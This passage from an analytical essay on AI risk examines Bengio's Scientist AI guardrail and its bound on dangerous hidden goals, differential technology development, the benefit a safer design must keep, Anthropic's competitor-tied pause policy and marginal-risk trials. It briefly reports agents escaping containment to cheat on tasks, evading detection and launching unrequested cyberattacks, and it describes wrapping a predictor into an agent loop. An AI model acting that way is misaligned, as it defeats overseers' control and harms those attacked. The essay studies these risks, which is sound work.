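Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Among all the predictors that are about equally accurate, let R be the largest share that would be dangerous before any training, and let C be the most that training could multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

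If one in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The theorem is simple algebra, and the dispute is about the size of its two numbers, R and C. Bengio and Richardson's team argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor supervising a mental-health chatbot would have to make the same kind of mistake 100 times with each of 100 users. If each mistake had a 1 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. But errors often have a common cause, and a predictor that misunderstands one kind of manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason. The theorem does not assume independence, and the team calls the 1 percent illustrative, but nobody can compute R or C directly. Finding many dangerous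 predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but a search that failed to find them would not prove it.

The guardrail's baseline is saying nothing. It withholds an answer if giving it would raise the probability of harm too far above that baseline. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumes silence is the cautious choice. When a doctor asks about a poisoned patient, silence may do more harm than a doubtful answer, so a guardrail for medical use would need a different baseline.

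LawZero's summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), acknowledges that the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that someone builds around the predictor.

### Differential technology development

Governments and donors can influence which design arrives first. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues recommend delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. They group the risk-reducing technologies into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is a defense against a dangerous virus, a more secure laboratory for handling the virus is a safety technology, and solar power is a substitute for coal. Scientist AI would be a substitute when scientists use it instead of an agent, and a safety technology when it checks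 one.

Relative timing is what matters. If a risky system will be ready in three years and a safer substitute in five, speeding up the substitute by one year still leaves a year in which only the risky system exists. Also delaying the risky system by a year would make both available at the same time.

This works only if people can tell in advance which technologies are dangerous and can change when they arrive. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), a later version under a new title, concludes that both are sometimes possible. AI is a hard case because the same research can contribute to both safer and more dangerous designs. For example, better scientific predictions could improve a guardrail and also help an agent plan.

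A safer design may be weak today because little effort has gone into developing it. Companies had little reason to develop replacements for CFCs until governments restricted CFCs, and safer AI may be behind for the same reason. LawZero started with roughly a ten-thousandth of the $380 billion or so that Anthropic was worth in February 2026. The comparison is loose because a company's value is not its research budget, but it suggests that the two designs have not had the same chance to develop.

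### How much benefit a safer design has to deliver

Suppose the riskier AI has a benefit B and a safer design would deliver a fraction f of it. Choosing the riskier AI then gains (1 − f)B, and it is justified against the safer design only if

(1 − f) × B > extra expected harm

This is the same test as for any product and its alternative, with B in place of B_p and fB in place of B_a. If the riskier AI raises the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the extra expected harm is Δp × L. The table uses the figures from the delay calculation, in which AI brings 50 years of benefits and a catastrophe destroys either those benefits alone or those benefits plus an equal amount that people already have.

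| Extra probability of catastrophe | Riskier AI is justified if f is below (only the benefits are lost) | Riskier AI is justified if f is below (existing goods are lost too) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 5 points | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10 points | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 25 points | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the riskier design is very dangerous, a safer one can be the better choice even with much less benefit. But someone who thinks the riskier design adds only 1 point of danger should reject a safer design that loses even a twentieth of the benefit.

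Delay also lowers f. A design that delivers the full benefit two years late has an f of 48/50, or 0.96. If it arrives two years late and delivers only 90 percent of the benefit, f is about 0.86.

The fraction f varies between uses. In a hypothetical case, half of AI's benefit is in medicine, where f is 0.8, a tenth is in weather and similar forecasting, where f is 1, and the rest is in office work and software, where f is 0.3. Overall, f is then 0.62. If the main danger is that the risky system escapes control, people run that risk as soon as anyone builds it, so using safe tools for forecasting and keeping the risky system for office work may reduce the risk very little. In that case, the test should use the overall fraction.

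### Evidence on the fraction

Advocates of safer designs say f is high. Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" without AI that is autonomous, general and highly capable. *A song for a better future with AI*, a post on a forum about effective charity, makes a similar claim for narrow tools such as AlphaFold. But Aguirre concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

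Weather forecasting supports them best. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The Centre reported that the AI model did up to 20 percent better on some measures, and the model used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. It learned from decades of past weather and only forecasts the weather. A more capable general AI might help engineers design a better forecasting model, but for this job f is already close to 1.

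The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a specialized AI system that helps radiologists read mammograms. Nearly 106,000 women took part, and the final results appeared in *The Lancet* in early 2026. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with the system, compared with 73.8 percent when two radiologists read the images without it, and the radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. This is good evidence of a benefit over ordinary care, but it can't be used to estimate f because nobody in the trial used a general model.

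The evidence from biology is less clear. Insilico Medicine used specialized software to choose both a target and a molecule for treating a fatal lung disease. In a trial it published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The trial had only 71 patients. It suggests that the drug may work, but it does not show how much sooner the software found it than chemists would have.

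General models have also made discoveries. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, reports that laboratories have confirmed findings from several "AI scientists", which propose hypotheses and experiments, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to a better hypothesis is still often anecdotal. General models have done best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of attempts cheaply. An experiment on living cells is slow and expensive, and may settle only part of a question. Claude's disputed enzyme discovery fits this pattern.

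Some of these discoveries count in favor of safer designs. In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, a general language model writes programs and an automatic checker scores them. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. It stops when its task is done and cannot act outside that task, so Drexler could call it a service and Aguirre a tool. A discovery by a general model is evidence for a low f only if the safer design would have excluded that model or the way people used it.

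An analyst also cannot find f by comparing lists of successes. Suppose specialized tools alone would bring a benefit of 60, general agents alone 10, and the two together 100, because agents can run the tools day and night. Then f is 60/100, or 0.6. Adding agents to the tools raises the benefit by 40, while adding tools to the agents raises it by 90, so neither contribution matches what that kind of AI achieves alone. To measure f, researchers would have to give similar laboratories the same budget, let only some of them use the riskier AI, and compare what they produced. On present evidence, f is near 1 for prediction tasks with plenty of data and unknown for open-ended research, the area where hopes for advanced AI are greatest.

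### Objections to the safer designs

Critics can object that a system with no goals will be a weaker scientist. Zitnik argues that AI for biomedicine has to work on problems for days or months and learn from experimental results as they arrive. Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset and would not learn from the effects of its own answers while in use. Bengio and colleagues reply that its probabilities are enough to choose good experiments, since it can work out which result would best separate two theories. Researchers could add the results to the data for the next round of training. This might preserve most of the benefit, but waiting for each round would delay the research.

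LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety do not conflict does not answer this objection, because accuracy is only part of B. A system can be perfectly accurate about which drug would work and still leave people to do everything else.

A second problem is cost. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches, and that LawZero needs donors, governments or companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. If a guardrail as large as the agent checks every step, the computing bill could roughly double. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports his view that most leading companies still favor agents because of pressure to earn quick profits and cut costs. Since a company's profit is not the same as society's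 benefit, the higher bill casts more doubt on whether companies will adopt the design than on whether they should.

The most serious objection is that someone could turn a safe design into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could write a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and reports what happened. The whole system would then act as if it had goals, even though the predictor itself would still have none. They propose using a second copy of the predictor to block dangerous questions and answers, but admit that technical measures alone are not enough.

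If ten companies had Scientist AI and each had a 5 percent chance of turning it into an uncontrolled agent, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would do so. The design would then need strict limits on access to keep its advantage. Aguirre accepts such limits for powerful tools, because users can usually remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can still hurt people, and a superintelligence to a pet tiger.

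Even so, critics can cite some real harm from agents. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, by Bengio, reviews incidents from the summer of 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. These incidents do not establish the probability of a catastrophe, but they show that the danger comes partly from agents acting on their own, which the safer designs are meant to prevent.

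### The rival developer as the baseline

The best case for comparing a company's AI with a rival's depends on how many companies can build it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that when many can, "the 'how' matters enormously". The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. The risk that people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it, and on whether the developer is willing to hold it back. If a careful company quits, the danger remains without that company's safeguards. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic likewise argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

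Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent if a careful company stopped developing AI. By staying, the company lowers the risk by 3 points through research and better safeguards, but raises it by 1 point because rivals hurry to keep up. The risk is 18 percent, so the company should stay. If the rivals' hurry adds 4 points instead of 1, the risk is 21 percent, and the company makes the world less safe by staying, however good its own safeguards are.

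Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, setting out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) lists among the policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks and that laws in California and New York adopted the idea. Anthropic might not have had this influence if other developers hadn't had to compete with it.

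Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version committed the company to pausing if it could not meet the required safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments about competitors in an appendix. Pauses no longer apply if Anthropic believes that it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports the company's argument that pausing alone could leave the world less safe because developers with weaker protections would set the pace. An executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions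 to avoid slowing development*.

When the baseline is rival developers' AI, it makes sense to tie a pause to a lead. A company six months ahead can stop for four months to improve its safeguards and still be first. If a company level with its rivals pauses for four months, someone else's system arrives first, perhaps with worse safeguards.

Under this rule, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and has a commercial interest in deciding that it is not. If three companies are level and all follow the rule, none pauses, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. Each company's decision to continue also becomes part of the baseline the next company uses. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to remain more protective than that developer.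 A regulator should therefore compare the present race with a pause by every company, as it would for firms that share a market. Anthropic's proposals for joint limits on the pace of progress are consistent with this.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back an unsafe model "if someone else did it first". He thinks breaking the earlier promise will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. A commenter in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that if the promise had always depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have said so in the original. The change matters for the baseline as well as for honesty, because rivals are more likely to pause if they believe a promise to pause. A company that predicts its rivals won't pause, and weakens its own promise, makes that prediction more likely to come true.

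Comparing a company's AI with its rivals' AI also does little to defend a company that is ahead, because a company with a one-year lead brings both the benefits and the danger forward by a year.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy still included the appendix on competitors. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Pausing release is a smaller step than stopping training, but it should still produce evidence about the baseline. If customers quickly get equally capable models elsewhere, the replacement argument is strong for releases. If rivals also slow down, the prediction that they would carry on regardless was too pessimistic.

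### Marginal risk and the biology trial

Developers and researchers also measure harm by comparing AI with existing tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues argued that analysts should measure the *marginal risk* of AI models that anyone can download, meaning the risk these models add beyond existing technology, such as search engines, or beyond models that companies keep private. Showing that a model can explain how to make a pathogen isn't enough to establish marginal risk if a library book explains it as well.

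Kapoor and colleagues set out steps for measuring marginal risk. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk and the defenses that exist without the model, and then looks for evidence of how much risk the model adds. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps.

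*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that used this approach. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI chatbots or with only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Result | AI users | Internet users |
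|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row represents only 4 people who succeeded with AI and 5 who succeeded without it. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points fewer completions with AI to 6 points more, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. AI users did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial is evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not show how much later models help, or how much any model helps a trained biologist.

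Comparing each new model only with the one before can miss a large increase in risk over time. If each model adds 10 percent to the risk of the previous one, every developer can truthfully call its marginal risk small, but after ten models the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. A regulator can detect this increase by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2022.

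### One baseline for benefit and another for harm

A developer that measures its AI's harm against existing tools has to measure the benefit the same way. The biology trial shows why, because its participants were learning ordinary laboratory skills, such as growing cells, that both students and terrorists need. If AI added little to what novices could do with the internet, it added little danger from novices and little help for them. A developer cannot cite that result as proof of safety and also claim that the same models transformed laboratory training.

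A company's AI should also be compared with what rivals would build without it. In an invented example, the industry without one company has a benefit of 90 and an expected harm of 60. With that company, the benefit rises to 100 and the expected harm to 75, because the race speeds up. If every company built a safer design instead, the benefit would be 80 and the expected harm 20.

| Baseline | Benefit added | Harm added | Net |
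|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Rivals' AI only | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Safer design at every company | 20 | 55 | −35 |
| No AI for benefit, rivals' AI for harm | 100 | 15 | 85 |

In the last row, the company gets credit for every disease that AI cures but blame only for the danger that its rivals would not have caused. The result is more than three times as favorable as any consistent comparison. A more careful company could pass a consistent comparison. If its presence lowered the harm from 60 to 55, it would add 10 units of benefit and remove 5 of harm compared with its rivals alone, for a net gain of 15, though it still could not claim all 100 units of benefit.

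Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz made a related complaint about analysts who count the harmful side effects of regulations but ignore the helpful ones. Kapoor and colleagues largely avoided this error because they discussed both the added risk of open models and their benefits over private ones.

Anthropic's documents use two baselines, no AI and rivals' AI, but do not clearly use one for benefits and the other for dangers. In the same essays, Amodei describes both the benefits of AI as a whole, such as cures for most major diseases, and its dangers, measuring both against no AI. The February policy uses rivals as the baseline for the danger of pausing. In it, Anthropic also warns that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to advance the public benefit. The comparison is consistent if this means the benefit they could provide beyond their rivals', but not if it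 means all the good their AI would do, because patients would get many of the same cures from a competitor.

The hope of curing diseases is a reason for someone to build advanced AI, while the threat from rivals is a reason for a particular company to take part. A company or its defenders make an error when they add the benefit of cures to the harm threatened by rivals and present the total as the case for the company's own product.
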